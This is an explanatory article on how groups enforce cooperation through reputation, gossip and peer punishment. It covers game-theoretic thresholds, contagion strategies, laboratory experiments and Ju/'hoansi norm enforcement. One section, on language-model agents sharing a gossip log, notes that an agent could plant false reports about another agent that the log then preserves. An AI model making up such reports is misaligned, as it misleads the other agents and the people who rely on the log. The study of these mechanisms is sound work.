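# Peer monitoring and reporting of misbehaviour among cooperating agents

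## Why misbehaviour that happened elsewhere is hard to punish

In peer monitoring, members of a group enforce its norms without a court or a manager. They watch one another, share what they have seen, and make things harder for anyone who breaks the norms. Biologists, economists and anthropologists have studied this in foraging bands, markets and laboratory games, and computer scientists have recently begun to study it among AI agents. Peers can only punish misbehaviour they know about, and often the victim is the only witness to cheating.

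Suppose agents A and B agree on Monday to help each other with a job. B does its part, but A takes the help and gives nothing back. On Tuesday A meets C, who would refuse to help if it knew what A had done. C was busy elsewhere on Monday and has heard nothing, so it helps, and A cheats again. By Wednesday A has moved on to D. B would refuse to help A again, but in a large group the two may not meet for months. For C and D, what A did on Monday is *absent misbehaviour*, a breach of a norm that the agents now in a position to punish did not witness because it happened earlier or elsewhere.

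How much A can misbehave without being punished depends on how often A and B meet, how likely news of the misbehaviour is to spread, and how much A cares about the future. Game theorists can calculate this in simple models.

### Two games and two kinds of reciprocity

In the *donation game*, a player may pay a cost c to give another player a larger benefit b. Paying counts as cooperation, and keeping the money counts as defection. If both players have this choice in the same round, each gets b − c when both give and nothing when neither does, so both prefer the first outcome. But a player who keeps its money is better off by c whatever the partner does, so a selfish player has no reason to give when strangers play the game only once.

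Repeated interaction changes this by allowing *direct reciprocity*, which means helping those who have helped you. The best-known form is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) shows that direct reciprocity can evolve only if the probability w that the same two individuals meet again exceeds c/b. The two players must also recognise each other, remember what happened, and meet again often enough.

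*Indirect reciprocity* means helping those who are known to have helped others. B's experience with A can guide C, who has never dealt with A. Even a single encounter can be enough, according to *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021), provided that the experience reliably reaches A's future partners as reputation. *Reputation* is what others believe about an agent's past conduct and use in deciding how to treat it. Nowak compares direct reciprocity to barter and indirect reciprocity to an economy with money, where reputation is the money. The donation game is the standard setting for studying indirect reciprocity. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), theorists like it because it excludes direct reciprocity and leaves only the question of how a third party should revise its opinion of a donor after seeing one act.

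Many real problems involve more than two parties. The usual model for these is the *public goods game*, in which players pay into a common pot, the pot grows by some factor, and everyone gets an equal share. Suppose four players have 10 each and the pot doubles. If all of them pay in everything, each ends with 20. If one pays nothing, the pot of 30 doubles to 60 and everyone gets 15, so that player ends with 25, including the 10 it kept. A player gets back only half of each unit it pays in, so every player gains by letting the others pay.

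Both games need an assumption about who sees what. Under *private monitoring*, only the parties to an interaction see what happened in it, as with A and B on Monday. Under *public monitoring*, everyone sees what happened, or sees the same signal of it. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* criticises many studies of indirect reciprocity for assuming public monitoring, when social information in real life is often incomplete. Assuming public monitoring removes the difficulty C faced on Tuesday.

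### What a cheat has to lose

Let b be 3 and c be 1, and let both players choose in every round whether to give. When both give, each nets 2 per round. A player who takes the partner's gift and keeps its own money nets 3, so cheating once gains it 1, the cost it saved.

The cheat has to weigh this gain against later losses. Suppose that with probability q everyone learns of the defection, and that they then never help the cheat again. The cheat then loses 2 in every round that follows. How much these losses matter now depends on the *discount factor* γ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. It is easiest to think of γ as the chance that there will be a next round. A player can then expect γ/(1 − γ) further rounds on average, which is one round when γ = 0.5 and nine when γ = 0.9.

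Giving pays if the cost saved by cheating is no larger than the expected loss, which is the chance of exposure, times the loss per round, times the number of rounds still to come:

c ≤ q × (b − c) × γ/(1 − γ)

Solving for γ gives

γ ≥ c/(c + q(b − c))

With q = 1, so that every defection becomes known, the threshold is 1/3, and a player who expects even half a further round does better by giving. With q = 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.83, which means five further rounds. A one-in-ten chance of losing 2 in each of those rounds is an expected loss of 1, which equals what the player saved by cheating. With q = 0, the threshold is 1, which no player who discounts the future can meet.

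The first of these numbers agrees with a result in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which analyses a slightly different donation game. In that game, players take turns as donor and recipient and never meet the same partner twice. The paper shows that when everybody sees everything, cooperation can last if γ ≥ c/b. The formula above also reduces to c/b at q = 1.

Now suppose that news never travels and only the victim punishes. There are 100 players, paired at random in each round. After Monday, B always refuses A, while the other 98 carry on as before. A has a one in 99 chance of drawing B in any later round, so the calculation is the same as before with 1/99 in place of q. A loses 2 each time it meets B and loses nothing otherwise, so it must expect half a meeting with B to cancel the gain of 1 from cheating. That requires 49.5 expected further rounds, which puts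 the threshold at 99/101, about 0.98. Cheating everyone in turn doesn't change the threshold, because each new victim adds the same small gain and the same small risk.

| Who punishes | Chance that a later round brings the penalty | Lowest γ at which giving pays | Further rounds a player must expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, always | 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Everyone, if the news gets out (one time in ten) | 0.1 | 0.83 | 5 |
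| The victim alone, 10 players | 1/9 | 0.82 | 4.5 |
| The victim alone, 100 players | 1/99 | 0.98 | 49.5 |
| The victim alone, 1,000 players | 1/999 | 0.998 | 499.5 |

In a group of ten, then, a grudge does about as much work as a rumour mill that fails nine times in ten. In a group of a thousand it does next to nothing, and this is the arithmetic behind the remark in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* that direct reciprocity cannot explain cooperation in societies so large that people don't keep meeting. (Punishment can also spread without any reports, if victims turn on everyone they meet afterwards, but the table leaves this possibility out.)

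The thresholds establish only that universal giving is an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. Universal refusal is also an equilibrium, at any γ and any q, because nobody gains by being the only one to give. A group above the threshold can therefore sustain cooperation once it exists, but may never get it started. If everyone also knows which round is the last, nobody has a reason to give in that round. Nobody can then lose anything by cheating in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Zhu and colleagues prove that in their game with a known end, selfish players defect throughout even when everything is public.

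In the example, q is the probability that the news gets out, after which everybody has it permanently. Otherwise it stays hidden. Nowak's rule for indirect reciprocity, q > c/b, looks similar, but his q is the probability that a player knows its partner's reputation. His rule has no discount factor because it describes what natural selection favours, not what a forward-looking player would choose. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) uses the same kind of q as Nowak. Two agents meet at random, each sees the other's reputation with probability q, and each treats a partner it has no information about as good.

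This second kind of ignorance is much worse for cooperation. With b = 3 and c = 1 as before, if only one partner in ten recognises a known cheat, the other nine still give, so the cheat collects 2.7 per round on average and gives nothing, while honest players net 2. Patience doesn't help, because the cheat is ahead in every round, and q has to rise above one third before any player has a reason to give. A rumour that reaches everyone one time in ten can therefore deter a patient cheat, but one that reaches only a tenth of the group every time can't.

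### Talking about what is not here

*Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* (Giardini, Balliet and colleagues, 2021) lists three ways to learn about another agent: previous interactions, direct observation, and the exchange of information about third parties. Learning from an interaction with A comes too late for C, who finds out by being cheated on Tuesday. C could have observed A's behaviour directly only by being there on Monday. Otherwise, C needs a *report*, which is a message telling its receiver what some agent did in an interaction the receiver did not see. A report is *gossip* when it passes between peers about someone who is absent, usually with a judgement attached. Giardini and colleagues argue that gossip becomes important particularly in large groups, where agents have few opportunities to watch others directly.

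An agent can report misbehaviour that happened elsewhere only if it can communicate about things remote in space or time, which most animal signals don't allow. The linguist Charles Hockett called this capacity *displacement* in *The Origin of Speech* (1960), where he listed it among 13 "design-features" of language for comparing the communication systems of humans, animals and machines. Hockett thought displacement was almost unique to humans and definitely lacking in the calls of our closest relatives. A gibbon, for example, gives its danger call while the danger is present. The exception he allowed was the honeybee, which returns to the hive and dances faster or slower depending on how far away the nectar is.

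He also offered an openly speculative account of how displacement might have begun. An early hominid sees a predator without being seen, returns silently to the band, perhaps out of fear, and gives the danger call only once it gets there. The others react to an animal that none of them can see, and the delay gives the whole band a better chance of escape. As in every report, the others act on the word of an individual who was there when they were not.

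Displacement is necessary for reporting A, but not sufficient. The late danger call conveys one fact, and the band doesn't need to know which leopard was there, but C needs to know *which agent* cheated. B can recognise A on sight and punish it. To warn C, B must identify A by a name or description that C can match to A when they meet, and must convey what A did, which may be something nobody in the group has done before. This also requires what Hockett called productivity, the capacity to produce messages that nobody has heard before and have others understand them. Bees have some productivity too, but only for messages about places.

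An agent that can report events the listener didn't see can also make a *false report*, which accuses another agent of something it did not do. B might tell C that A cheated when A did not, either by mistake or as a lie. C can't check what happened, so it can't tell whether the report is true, mistaken or a lie.

Speech also does not last until the hearer is ready for it, as tracks and written records do, and Hockett counted this among the design-features. If B tells C on Monday night, D still knows nothing on Wednesday unless C repeats it. A *shared log*, a record of conduct or reports that all members of a group can read, lets D learn what B reported without the two ever being in the same place. In the inequality, it moves the group from the bad kind of q, where a few partners happen to know, towards the good kind, where everybody does.

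### Detecting, reporting and punishing

So far the example has taken q as given. In practice, q depends on agents noticing a defection, telling others about it, and acting on the report. If agents notice half of all defections and one witness in five speaks up, q is 0.1 and the threshold is back at 0.83, even if every listener is willing to punish.

Each of these jobs burdens the agent who does it and benefits others. *Second-order free-riding* means enjoying the order that punishment creates while leaving others to punish or report. (The first-order free rider is A.) It can happen at any of the three stages, and the stage where it causes problems differs between the two games.

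In the donation game, B notices misbehaviour without any effort, because the expected donation doesn't arrive. In the public goods game, the players may see only that the pot is smaller than it should be. Someone has to make an effort to find out who contributed too little, and every contributor would prefer that someone else do it.

Reporting is harder to explain. By the time B can warn C about A, B has already lost. A warning protects C and D, but it takes up B's time and may anger A. If B doesn't expect to meet A again and nobody rewards B for speaking, a selfish B keeps quiet. Theoretical work tends to overlook this. In the model of Zhu and colleagues, the recipient broadcasts a message to the whole community without reducing its own payoff, and in the cooperative equilibrium they describe, recipients tell the truth. They note that cooperation collapses if all recipients send untruthful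 messages. But B doesn't have a reason to report truthfully just because doing so leaves its payoff unchanged.

Punishment looks easy in the donation game. C punishes A by refusing to give, which saves C the cost c and protects it from being cheated, so C has no obvious reason to leave the punishing to others. The only difficulty is that C's refusal looks like cheating to a bystander who hasn't heard about A, so C may need to send its own report to explain the refusal.

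In the public goods game, a player can't punish only the holdout by withholding its own contribution, because that hurts the honest members equally. Punishing the holdout alone takes a targeted *peer sanction*, a penalty that one member of a group imposes on another for breaking a norm, such as a fine, a refusal of help or exclusion. In the earlier example of four players with 10 each, suppose that imposing a fine costs the punisher 6 and gets the holdout to contribute its 10 for one more round. The extra 10 doubles to 20, which gives each player 5. The punisher has spent 6 to gain 5, while the two players who did nothing gain 5 each. If the fine kept the holdout contributing for two rounds, the punisher would come out ahead, but each of the three would still do better if one of the others paid for the fine.

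### What a language-model agent remembers

Giardini and colleagues point out that models of indirect reciprocity assume that individuals have an unlimited capacity to track everyone's past actions and reputations, that this knowledge is public, and mostly that it is honest. Even direct reciprocity requires "a perfect recall of the previous interaction", according to *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*. People meet these conditions partly and unevenly. Whoever builds an AI system decides which of them hold for its agents.

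A language-model agent is a program that sends text to a language model and acts on the reply. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. Ordinary use does not change the model's internal parameters, so the agent can draw on Monday's encounter on Tuesday only if a record of it is in the model's context. If the conversation has ended, that record can come from two places. The software around the model may keep a private memory, such as notes on past encounters, and insert it into the context, or the agent may have access to a log that others also write to.

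Zhu and colleagues built agents with both. Before each decision, the model receives a description of the environment and its own selfish objective, the current observation, a private memory of its own experience, and the public gossip log. In a reflection step, it also reviews all this and considers how to do better for itself, and the software saves these reflections in its memory for later rounds. Each interaction has an actor, a witness who sees what the actor did, and an audience who learn of it only from the witness's message. In the Monday and Tuesday example, A is the actor, B is the witness, and C is part of the audience.

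Without the log, C knows no more about A than it did in the story. If B has no private memory either, it will treat A as a stranger once the conversation ends, and even direct reciprocity is impossible. An agent with a private memory but no log is in the position of the lone victim among 100 players, with its threshold of 0.98. With a log that everyone reads, q can approach 1, provided that B writes in it and A can't return on Wednesday under another name. Even if B and C run on the same model, C still needs the log, because the two copies share their training and probably much of their temperament, but not B's experience of what happened on Monday.

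Only experiments can settle whether such an agent weighs the future as the inequality assumes. An instruction to maximise long-term reward doesn't guarantee a stable γ. Perfect storage also doesn't make reports honest. If B made up what it wrote about A, the log preserves the false report and C will read it every time.

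## Anonymous strangers who cannot report: defection that spreads

Suppose C has no log to read, nobody to ask, and no way to tell A from any other agent. Monitoring is private, and players are paired at random each round. If a partner keeps its money, C can't punish that partner later because C won't recognise it. C can only refuse to give to whoever it meets next.

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sustain cooperation even when each agent knows only its own experience. His players follow a *contagion strategy*, in which each player gives until it cheats or a partner refuses it, and from then on refuses everybody. Each refusal can turn another giver into a refuser, and sooner or later the refusals reach the player who started them. A player who meets a refusal can infer that somebody has cheated, but not who or when.

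### A spread through six players

This example has six players, A to F, with b = 3 and c = 1 as before. On Monday A meets B, takes B's gift and gives nothing. The other four give as usual, so by evening only A and B intend to refuse whoever they meet.

On Tuesday A has a one in five chance of drawing B again. If it does, they refuse each other and refusal doesn't spread that day. Otherwise A cheats a second giver, say C, while B refuses D, who has never cheated anyone, so there are now four refusers. On Wednesday E and F have a one in five chance of drawing each other, in which case they go on giving. Otherwise each of them meets a refuser, and nobody in the group gives any more. The chance that everyone has stopped giving by Wednesday night is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

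| Day | Average number of refusers that morning | A's expected income | A's running lead over staying honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 3.00 | +1.00 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 2.40 | +1.40 |
| Wednesday | 3.6 | 1.44 | +0.84 |
| Thursday | 5.2 | 0.48 | −0.68 |
| Friday | 5.8 | 0.13 | −2.55 |

An honest player in a cooperating group nets 2 a day, so A is ahead through Wednesday and behind from Thursday. Adding up the discounted future gives a threshold for γ of about 0.61, which means 1.6 further rounds. By the deterrence inequality, the threshold is 0.33 if everyone learns of the cheating, and 0.71 if, in a group of six, only B holds a grudge. Contagion therefore deters A better than B's grudge alone does, and it doesn't require B to recognise A.

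However, the punishment falls on everyone. D is innocent but loses money on Tuesday, and from Wednesday it refuses other innocent players. By the weekend, six players are almost certainly earning nothing because one of them cheated once.

### Why the victim might keep giving

The threat is credible only if A prefers not to start the spread and B prefers not to delay it. B's condition is usually harder to meet.

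On Tuesday B knows that refusal has begun to spread. Refusing would leave B's payoff that day 1 higher than giving would. But if B's next partner is still a giver, B could keep that partner from becoming a refuser by giving, which would leave more givers for B to take from later in the week. Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, point out that a player in this position can delay the contagion but can't stop it. B has to decide whether the delay is worth giving up 1.

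In the six-player example, the delay is worth at most 0.96 to B, however patient B is, so it doesn't quite justify giving, which costs 1. If b rises from 3 to 4, the delay can be worth as much as 1.28, and B does better by giving if its γ is above about 0.86. A then has less to fear from defecting, because its victims may keep giving instead of spreading the defection.

This second condition is hard to meet because patience and a larger b, which make A afraid of destroying cooperation, also tend to make B reluctant to help destroy it. When b is 4, both conditions hold only if γ lies between roughly 0.53 and 0.86, since players cheat at lower values and won't punish at higher ones.

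The problem is worse in large groups. Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, explain that a victim may still have a lot of future cooperation to lose when only a small fraction of the population has met a defection. In a very large group, the number of refusers at first doubles every round. If B gives once, three players refuse on Wednesday instead of four, which delays the collapse by log₂(4/3), or about 0.4 rounds. At b = 3, this delay is worth about 1.2 to a very patient B, more than B loses by giving.

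Kandori's theorem avoids the problem by allowing the payoffs to vary. It establishes that, for a group of any fixed size, there are some payoffs for which contagion sustains cooperation. The more B loses by giving to a refuser, the more willing B is to refuse, so a large enough loss makes giving unattractive once defection has begun to spread. This result is less reassuring for a group that cannot change its payoffs.

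### A lottery that ends the punishment

Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, obtained a much stronger result by adding a shared random draw, which economists call *public randomisation*. After every round, all players see the same random number. If it falls in an agreed range, everyone ignores past defections and starts giving again.

The lottery solves the problem of overly patient victims by making the punishment milder, so that they have less to lose by refusing. In the game with b = 4, a γ of 0.95 is too high for plain contagion. If the lottery ends the punishment with probability one quarter after each round, a loss in the next round matters only if there is a next round and the punishment is still running. Players therefore weigh that loss by 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.71. This is within the workable range, so A still has enough to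 lose and B is again willing to refuse.

With the right odds, the punishment is just enough to deter the first offence. A victim has less cooperation left to protect than the first offender had, and so prefers to refuse to cooperate. Ellison shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation in this way, however strong the temptation to cheat and however large the loss to a player whose partner cheats.

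Very patient players can sustain cooperation without the lottery by treating one long game as several games in rotation. Suppose cheating on a Monday leads only to refusals on later Mondays, and every other day of the week has its own separate history. If γ is 0.95 from one day to the next, it is 0.95⁷, or about 0.70, from one Monday to the next, and plain contagion works again within each of the seven games.

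The lottery also lets the group recover from mistakes. Under Kandori's permanent punishment, one slip eventually ends all cooperation. If each of six players accidentally fails to give once in a thousand rounds, the first slip comes after about 167 rounds on average. With the one-in-four lottery, the same slip leads to an average of three rounds of spreading refusals, and then everyone gives again. Ellison proves that his equilibrium survives small amounts of noise and remains nearly efficient.

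Camera (2024) finds the same trade-off between deterring cheats and motivating punishers in a norm that combines direct sanctions with a community sanction that comes and goes in cycles. This norm deters cheating less well than permanent punishment does, but it gives players a stronger incentive to punish, which makes it the better norm under some conditions.

### A few players who always defect

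The results so far assume that every player is rational and knows that the others are. Ellison doubted this assumption. He wrote that contagion would not support cooperation if one player were "crazy" and always defected. Such a player would start the spread of defection in the first round and restart it every time the lottery ended it. In large populations, Ellison wrote, the assumption of universal rationality might be "both very important to the conclusions and fairly implausible".

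Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, prove a more general result that covers every equilibrium of the anonymous game, so no cleverer strategy can sustain cooperation. Suppose each player has some small chance of being a bad apple, a player who always defects. A rational player can always imitate one. If the group contains 40 bad apples and a rational player imitates them, everyone else faces the same behaviour as if there were 41.

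If the group threatens to end all cooperation once it contains 41 defectors, an imitator triggers the punishment only when there are exactly 40 real bad apples. In a large group any exact number is unlikely, so the threat does little to deter imitation. The same is true of any other threat, because the group can respond only to the number of defectors and not to who they are.

A rational player who imitates a bad apple therefore loses very little future cooperation. In equilibrium, bad apples can't earn much more than rational players, or the rational players would copy them. Yet whenever a rational player gives, a bad apple in the same round does better by at least what that player gave up. Both can be true only if rational players hardly ever give.

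The argument doesn't depend on the discount factor, so greater patience doesn't help. It does require what Sugaya and Wolitzky call a *smooth* distribution, meaning roughly that n and n + 1 bad apples are about equally likely. If everyone knew the exact number in advance, an imitator would stand out as one too many, and the proof would fail.

Their theorem also limits how often rational players can give in a group of a particular size. With b = 3 and c = 1, the limit is a fraction 5Δ of rounds, where Δ measures how much one extra bad apple changes the odds. Suppose each player independently has a 1% chance of being a bad apple. In a group of a million, Δ is about 0.004, so rational players can give in at most 2% of rounds. In a group of 10,000, the limit is about 20%. In a group of 100, with one bad apple on average, Δ is 0.37 and the limit exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out. Plain contagion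 would still fail in most groups of that size, because only 37% of them would have no bad apples.

In the same year, the same two economists and a third published an apparently opposite result. A *folk theorem* states, roughly, that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure on its own. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching* (Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) proves a folk theorem for anonymous players who have no records, no communication and no lottery. It covers far more than donation games and allows some pairs to meet more often than others. The only restriction on the game is "full dimensionality" (roughly, that the players' payoffs can vary independently of one another).

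The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions. Deb and colleagues assume a group of fixed size in which everyone is rational, and ask what happens as the players become more patient. Sugaya and Wolitzky allow for an uncertain number of bad apples, and ask what happens as the group grows, however patient its members are. Sugaya and Wolitzky's assumptions seem much closer to the conditions in any large group that strangers can join, where somebody is always confused, malicious or not paying attention.

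Letting players recognise one another doesn't always make cooperation possible. In *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) drop anonymity, so the group can reward or punish particular players. Cooperation still fails in large groups if the bad apples' action always earns more than the population average. In one of their examples, a large population can't sustain voluntary contributions to a public good if the bad apples never contribute.

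### Strangers in the laboratory

These theorems show what could happen if players settle on the right strategy. Duffy and Ochs tested whether people do settle on it, in 28 sessions with 344 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Two players who both cooperated earned 20 cents each, two who both defected earned 10 cents each, and a lone defector earned 30 cents while the other player got nothing. This is a donation game with b = 20 and c = 10, plus a fixed payment of 10. The game continued after each round with probability 0.90. With these numbers, contagion could in theory sustain full cooperation in any group of up to 30.

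In groups of 14 with a new random partner every round, about 43% of the students cooperated in the first round, but the rate over the whole session was only 7.5%, and it fell towards zero as they gained experience. Students in fixed pairs started at a similar level but cooperated more than half the time overall, and more often as the session went on. Random groups of six did no better than groups of 14. When the experimenters switched a group from fixed pairs to random partners midway, cooperation collapsed immediately. Switching the other way revived it.

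Most of the students were not determined to cheat. In three further sessions, Duffy and Ochs asked each student how many of the other 13 would have to cooperate before he or she would too. The share who answered "never" ranged from 21% to 50%. Nearly all the others would cooperate only if enough other students did, and the median number they required was eight. In the repeated game that followed, the overall cooperation rate was only 4.3%. Everyone could see the random number that decided whether the game continued, and groups could have used it as Ellison's lottery, but none used it to get out of mutual defection for long. A few players cooperated at the start of each new game, but some of them gave up as the session went on.

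Camera and Casari made the conditions more favourable to cooperation. They put 160 students at Purdue University into groups of four, with a continuation probability γ of 0.95. Cooperation was also more worthwhile, since the giver lost 5 points and the partner gained 20. Contagion could sustain full cooperation at any γ above 0.443, well below the actual 0.95. The same calculation for the Pittsburgh groups of six gives a threshold of about 0.74, compared with an actual γ of 0.90. The Purdue students cooperated 59.5% of the time, and more in later games than in earlier ones.

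In a follow-up with groups of 14, who played only one game, the rate was 23.6%. Group size clearly matters in this comparison, though Duffy and Ochs found no difference between groups of six and 14. Perhaps most of the effect occurs by the time a group reaches six. The gap between 23.6% and 7.5% in groups of equal size may come from the better payoffs and longer horizon at Purdue, or from the Pittsburgh students having many more games in which to become discouraged.

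After meeting a defector, the typical Purdue student behaved much as Kandori's theory assumes. The estimated probability of cooperating dropped by 43 to 55 percentage points and showed no sign of recovery after five rounds, so refusals did spread. But about 40% of individual choices didn't fit the strategy, a large share for a mechanism that relies on everyone following it. In a later experiment, reported in *Cooperative strategies in anonymous economies*, Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2012) found that permanent punishment described individuals' play badly and that strategies varied widely. Unlike in the earlier study, players didn't get better at coordinating on cooperation with experience.

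Camera and Casari also ran versions that relaxed one restriction at a time, all in groups of four.

| What the students could see or do | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| See only their own partner's action, with no names | 59.5% |
| See everyone's actions, with no names | 58.6% |
| See only their own partner's action, but pay 5 points to take 10 from that partner | 74.2% |
| See everyone's past actions, with names | 81.5% |

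Information about defections elsewhere in the group was useless without the defectors' names. Students who saw this information reacted much more strongly when their own partner defected than when someone in the other pair did.

Fines helped, even though a purely selfish player would never pay to impose one. Cooperators who met a defector imposed the fine 58% of the time. Of those who did, 75.5% cooperated again in the next round, compared with 46.7% of those who did not. Fining apparently let victims retaliate against the defector instead of defecting against the next stranger. This seems to have contributed more than deterrence did.

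Names raised cooperation most. Even with a full record of everybody's conduct, students mostly punished the people who had cheated *them* and largely ignored what those people had done to others. In the earlier example, C could see on Tuesday exactly what A had done to B, and usually gave anyway. This did little harm in a group of four, because any two players met in one round out of three and personal grudges alone could sustain cooperation at any γ above 0.5.

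## The Ju/'hoansi: enforcing norms by talking about people

The Ju/'hoansi, a Kalahari people called the !Kung in older books, are more willing than the Purdue students were to punish on behalf of others. When one of them breaks a norm, people who weren't the victim usually join in the criticism. Wiessner (2005), in *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen*, counted how often this happened and tracked the outcomes of the cases.

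In 1974 the Ju/'hoansi she studied got at least 90% of their living from hunting and gathering. By her second sample, in 1996–97, they got about 30% that way and the rest from government rations, wages, pensions and selling crafts. In both periods they lived in villages of 20 to 40 people and shared food widely. They accepted no leader who could give orders, and any adult could criticise any other.

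### What people complained about

Wiessner joined groups of more than three people for three or four hours at a time and took notes on everything they talked about, except when people were drunk. She noted who started any criticism, who the target was, who joined in, and what happened over the following days, weeks or months. Of the 308 conversations, 171 contained criticism and 22 contained praise. Only one included praise for generosity. Thanking someone for sharing implies that sharing is a favour, and favours create debts, which the Ju/'hoansi try hard to avoid.

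She didn't choose villages or months at random, and one offence could lead to several conversations. She therefore treats her percentages as a description of what she heard and puts little weight on significance tests.

| Issue | Times it came up | Share taken up by groups of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect of kin | 43 | 28% |
| Stinginess, greed or laziness | 32 | 84% |
| Acting the big shot | 29 | 100% |
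| Trouble-making | 27 | 78% |
| Keeping apart from others | 26 | 100% |
| Land and politics | 22 | 95% |
| Drunkenness | 21 | 100% |
| Sexual misconduct | 20 | 85% |
| Jealousy over possessions | 15 | 53% |

Only 32 of these 235 complaints were about people who regularly gave too little or took too much, even though most theories of peer punishment are about such free riders, like the holdout in the public goods game. Only five of the 32 were about not working enough, although every camp had able-bodied people who produced far less than others. The Ju/'hoansi mostly left these people alone. Lazy people did lose social standing, marriage prospects and exchange partners, which is closer to being refused help in the donation game than to being fined.

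Groups criticised offences that threatened to split the village or raise one person above the rest. Men made up half of the adults but 80% of the targets. People whom others rated as "strong", such as good hunters, healers and mediators, drew criticism about twice as often as average people, and people of low standing criticised them to their faces.

### Shouting across the camp

In 69% of the cases, the offender was present or within earshot. In another 21%, close relatives were there and were sure to pass the criticism on. In the remaining 10%, the offender was out of reach, and people used the conversation to build a coalition that would punish later. Most of what Wiessner heard was therefore a spoken sanction by peers rather than gossip, if gossip means talk about someone absent.

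But the same words can both shame the offender and inform everybody else. On some evenings one person would do both by shouting a complaint loud enough to reach every hearth. This took little effort and brought q, the chance that the news gets out, close to 1.

Mockery, joking or mimicry made up 22% of the cases, outright complaint 41%, harsh criticism 35%, and criticism with violence 2%. People often began with the mildest form. Wiessner describes two men who showed off. Others first teased them, then criticised them harshly for days when they carried on. One man left for a few weeks after people refused to share meat with him. The other slaughtered one of his few cows and shared the meat.

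News of criticism seldom travelled beyond the camp unless the offence threatened other groups, as adultery and violence did, or made a good story. Inside a camp, people may not need much news to deter cheating. By the arithmetic of the Monday and Tuesday example, a victim's grudge alone deters a cheat in a village of 30 if the cheat expects 14.5 further rounds, and people who share food every day soon reach that number. Talk probably matters more when an offence has no single victim or happens out of sight.

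In one such case in 1974, two groups went to their summer territories and hinted that visitors weren't welcome. People at the main camp who had rights to the same land recited genealogies to prove their claim and rallied the other co-owners. When members of one absent group heard that a coalition was forming, they came back briefly and invited others to join them. The other group stayed away, and some of the coalition spent a few weeks on the disputed land. Relations remained tense for several years.

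### Judging what nobody else saw

Neglect of kin was the most common complaint and the one outsiders were least willing to take up. The Ju/'hoansi explained that they "do not know their hearts", meaning they couldn't tell why someone had failed to give food or help on a particular occasion. Under private monitoring, an outsider who hears that A gave nothing doesn't know whether A was mean or had nothing to give. When groups did join in, they usually supported old or disabled people who were too weak to press their own demands.

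Some reports were false. According to the Ju/'hoansi, 15 of the complaints came purely from jealousy, when someone accused a neighbour of greed or showing off because the neighbour owned more. All 15 met with counter-criticism, and people eventually told the accusers that they were jealous and should be quiet. But this count includes only the false accusations that listeners recognised. Wiessner would have recorded a successful lie as an ordinary complaint. Possessions are also easier to check in a small camp than what somebody did on a distant hunt.

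### What the criticism achieved and what it cost

In 66 of the 171 cases, the target heard the message and made no visible response, but Wiessner estimates that about a third of these people changed their behaviour later. In another 22 cases, the target took corrective action or considered it. Together, these make up roughly one case in four. This figure leaves out people who behaved well for fear of being the next target, an effect that can't be measured by studying actual complaints.

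Group criticism was harder to ignore. Criticism from one person got no visible response 63% of the time, compared with 30% for criticism from a group. In another third of the group cases, opinion had turned against the offender but nothing more had happened yet.

Sometimes the offender outmanoeuvred the group. In the 1990s one village tried to depose an ageing leader, whose critics kept talking about how much tea and sugar he secretly consumed. Whenever his standing was about to fall to a new low, he killed a large animal and shared the meat, or performed brilliantly for tourists, and he remained leader until he died.

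Wiessner examined 124 cases of group punishment to see how often the critics suffered for it, leaving out cases that two people could have settled between themselves. In 11 of the 124, the critics later faced tension, a halt in sharing, broken ties or the loss of a camp member. None of the 11 concerned sharing or free-riding, and the three worst were about land.

She thinks people lose so little by punishing others because of Ju/'hoansi customs, not because of the nature of punishment. Everyone may criticise, so no single enforcer attracts all the resentment. Men often leave it to women to criticise other men when a confrontation between men might end in a fight. Nobody has to take part, and in 85 of 128 group cases at least one person held back. To a game theorist, those who held back look like second-order free riders, but they also left the target with friends in the camp, which made it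 possible for the target to stay and make amends.

### What speech might have added

Several accounts of human evolution give talk a central role in cooperation, and they imply different things about a group that has no language.

Robin Dunbar argued in *Grooming, Gossip and the Evolution of Language* (1996) that speech replaced grooming. Monkeys and apes maintain their alliances by picking through each other's fur, one partner at a time. Primates with a larger neocortex tend to live in larger groups, and from this pattern Dunbar extrapolated a natural group size of about 150 for humans. Holding such a group together by grooming would take around 40% of the day, about twice what any other primate spends. A speaker can reach several listeners at once and tell them about people who are elsewhere. Dunbar also found that people spend about two-thirds of their conversation on social matters. (The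 figure of 150 is shaky, because the statistical uncertainty around it is enormous.)

On his account, a group without language stays small, and its members know only about conduct they have seen. The Ju/'hoansi partly fit this account, since mockery bonded the people who joined in. But a harsh complaint, unlike grooming, signals a break in the relationship, and the usual reply was "Everybody rejects me."

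Christopher Boehm put more weight on coalitions. He surveyed ethnographies of small societies and ranked their sanctions from ridicule and gossip through ostracism to homicide. In his view, people in egalitarian bands want to dominate one another as much as people elsewhere do, but the others join together to stop anyone who tries. *Evaluating social contract theory in the light of evolutionary social science* describes the result as an equilibrium in which the power of others keeps each person's competitive instincts in check.

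Richard Wrangham went further in *The Goodness Paradox* (2019). He argued that language let weaker men agree in advance to kill a bully at little risk to themselves, and that over many generations these executions bred hot-tempered aggression out of our species. He cites reports of such killings in many small societies. He also points out that modern humans have smaller faces and teeth than their ancestors, as dogs do compared with wolves. Chimpanzees occasionally kill a high-ranking male together, so allies could have attacked a bully without language. Speech would have let them plan the attack and safely find out beforehand who would join.
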